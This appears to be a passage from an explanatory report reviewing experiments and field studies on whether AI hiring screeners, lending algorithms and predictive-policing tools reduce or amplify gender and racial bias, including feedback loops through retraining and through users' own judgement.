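Randomised experiments make it easier to isolate what the AI changed. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two experiments run in late 2021 and early 2022. In the second, people from the tech industry evaluated real applicants for a web-development job. The researchers randomised whether evaluators saw applicants' names and whether they saw a score from commercial AI software. Evaluators who saw names but no AI score rated women substantially lower than men. The gap disappeared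 when the researchers either hid the names or showed the AI score alongside them.

This is strong evidence that AI advice can reduce human bias. Hiding the names also removed the gap, so differences between the men's and women's applications cannot easily explain it. But other AI scores would not necessarily help. The researchers estimate that their tool would have reduced the number of women among the top applicants, compared with using no AI, only if it had been substantially biased against them. Some tools may be that biased.

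The same three economists and Edwin Ip then ran a larger experiment with 3,296 applicants for American tech jobs, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026). Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently scored the same recorded interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores than on those based on the recruiters' scores, and the share of underrepresented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, was over 7 points higher.

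More women on a shortlist could mean that the AI corrected a bias against women or that it favoured them. To help tell which, the researchers looked up the applicants' careers a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work and at what level, so the AI was probably picking up something useful that the recruiters missed. But the test is imperfect, because the employers who later hired the applicants may have been biased themselves.

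The new process also changed who remained in the applicant pool. About 40% of applicants completed a recorded interview, compared with about 85% who continued when there was no interview, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. Women made up about 44% of the original applicants, so a difference of that size would reduce their share of the pool to about 41%. The AI's shortlists more than offset this loss compared with the recruiters' shortlists, but they could not include women who had already dropped out.

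In the first experiment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, telling applicants that AI would assess them had the opposite effect and narrowed the gender gap in completed applications. The two results are compatible because the earlier experiment changed only what applicants believed about their assessor, while the later one made them record answers without an interviewer. An employer can therefore gain female applicants by using AI to score applications but still lose some of them if it has applicants record their answers alone.

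Other comparisons also favour AI. Pisanelli (2022) found that automated résumé screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters, according to *Computer says 'no'* (2023). A machine-learning screener studied by Cowgill (2020) chose better candidates than human reviewers did and raised interview rates for people with untraditional backgrounds, according to *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025).

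The largest experiment provides less evidence about bias than its size suggests. *Voice AI in Firms*, by Jabarian and Henkel, reports an experiment that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a job interview with either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. The jobs were entry-level customer-service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Jabarian told Chicago Booth that applicants reported half as much gender discrimination with the AI interviewer. But applicants seldom know how an interviewer treated anyone else, so their reports are evidence of how fair the interview felt, not of a smaller gap in offers between men and women.

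AI can also widen gaps, depending on its design. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman used a large company's records to simulate which applicants different algorithms would have chosen to interview. An ordinary algorithm that learned from past outcomes picked better candidates than the company's recruiters, but far fewer Black and Hispanic ones. A second algorithm gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, because interviewing them would give the company new information. It also picked better candidates than the recruiters, and it selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than they did.

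Most of these studies depended on a company's cooperation or on a tool a vendor agreed to supply. Their results, like those of Warden AI's audits, may therefore make AI look better than the average product is.

### Lending with and without algorithms

Bias is easier to measure in some American mortgages than in hiring, where studies rarely have an agreed measure of who deserved the job. Government-backed companies or agencies cover most of the loss if these mortgage borrowers default, so a lender has little risk-based reason to charge one borrower more than another with the same credit score and the same size of loan relative to the property's value. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era* (2022), by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues, used this fact to compare interest rates and found that Black and Latino borrowers paid more than similar White borrowers. At online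 lenders that rely on algorithms, the gap was about as large as at other lenders for one major type of mortgage and smaller for some loans of another type.

In a 2019 working paper, the same researchers had estimated that the gap was about 40% smaller at algorithmic lenders than at face-to-face lenders. The published result is more mixed, but neither version suggests that algorithms widened racial gaps in mortgage rates compared with traditional lenders.

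*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), by Sabrina Howell, Theresa Kuchler and colleagues, found that traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms when they automated their processing of small-business loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. The US government guaranteed these loans but let private lenders decide which firms to serve. However, automating paperwork is different from having AI predict who will repay, and some of the increase came because automation made small loans worth a bank's time.

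Better prediction can also widen inequality. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, compared machine learning with an older statistical method on American mortgage data. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning, and the researchers' economic model predicted wider differences in interest rates. Because the study compared two statistical methods, it does not show how machine learning compares with loan officers. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's example of the online lender that overestimated women's risk does not show this either, since women might have paid more or less at a bank branch.

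### Feedback through training data

Suppose a retail chain retrains its AI hiring screener every year on the people it hired. A woman the screener wrongly rejected never gets the chance to show she could do the job, and the new version learns from a workforce the old one helped select. The Gender Equity Policy Institute describes this feedback as amplifying bias.

Feedback can also reduce bias. Suppose the screener starts with a gap of two percentage points and each retraining multiplies the gap by the same number. If that number is 1.2, the gap grows to about 5 points after five rounds. If it is 0.8, the gap shrinks to about 0.7 points. Researchers therefore need to measure the multiplier to show that bias will grow, because showing that a system's output enters its training data is not enough.

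Whether an AI system amplifies bias depends partly on how much useful information its training data contain. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, trained a neural network to judge whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sad, but the researchers labelled 53% as sad. When the other labels were correct, the network copied the 3-point bias without enlarging it. When the labels were otherwise random, it answered "sad" every time, because it could learn nothing from the faces and its best strategy was to always give the more common answer. A hiring system trained on unreliable judgements of who was a good manager could exaggerate a small preference for men in the same way.

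In *To predict and serve?* (2016), a simulation rather than a trial, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a predictive-policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to neighbourhoods where police had already made many arrests, although survey data suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. New arrests there would then raise the algorithm's estimate of crime in the same neighbourhoods.

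*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler, used data from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. It found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days when officers followed an algorithm's predictions and days when they followed those of human analysts. Two of the three researchers had co-founded the company that sold the software. The算法 predicted burglaries and car thefts. Records of these crimes depend less on where officers look than drug arrests do, so the trial does not rule out the loop that Lum and Isaac described.

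### Feedback through people's own judgement

Bias can also pass from a system to its users and stay with them when they decide alone. In their main experiment, Glickman and Sharot had 50 people judge whether groups of faces looked sad. They answered "sad" 53% of the time, and a network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. New participants then judged more faces, giving their own answer each time before seeing the network's. The share of "sad" answers they gave rose from about 50% before they saw any of the network's answers to 61% in the last block of trials.

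Participants showed no clear drift when they saw other people's answers instead. When they saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, they reached only 55%. Both the stronger bias in the AI's answers and people's trust in AI therefore seem to have contributed to the drift.

Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they tested only one cycle. They did not train a second network on the answers of people influenced by the first, so they could not see whether the bias would keep growing, level off or fade. The process can also improve judgement. In another experiment, people estimated how many dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm made their own later estimates more accurate.

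In another experiment, more directly about gender and racial bias, Glickman and Sharot used the image generator Stable Diffusion to create pictures of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at these pictures for 1.5 seconds each, and then chose again. The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the share fell slightly, from 28% to 27%.

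Glickman and Sharot repeated the finding in a follow-up with a slightly different task. In an earlier experiment, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute similarly found that people who had classified images with a biased AI's help kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it. But both teams tested people soon after the exposure, and Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long the effect lasts. Guessing who is a financial manager is also very different from deciding whom to hire.

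Field data covering years are much scarcer. Over 27 months at Jobindex, the candidates whom recruiters contacted after looking at the AI's list became more balanced by gender. There was no significant trend among recruiters who skipped the list. This is some evidence against a growing bias in the recruiters' own judgement, although recruiters chose when to use the list and may have changed which jobs they used it for. The data cannot show the effect of feedback through training data, because Jobindex never retrained the model during the study.

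A better test would follow many employers that adopted the same kind of tool at different times and compare their hiring gaps before and after adoption. It would need to run through several rounds of retraining and include employers that never adopted the tool, since human hiring also changes over time. Researchers would also have to track applicants across employers, because a shared screener can reject the same person repeatedly without widening the gap at any single company.
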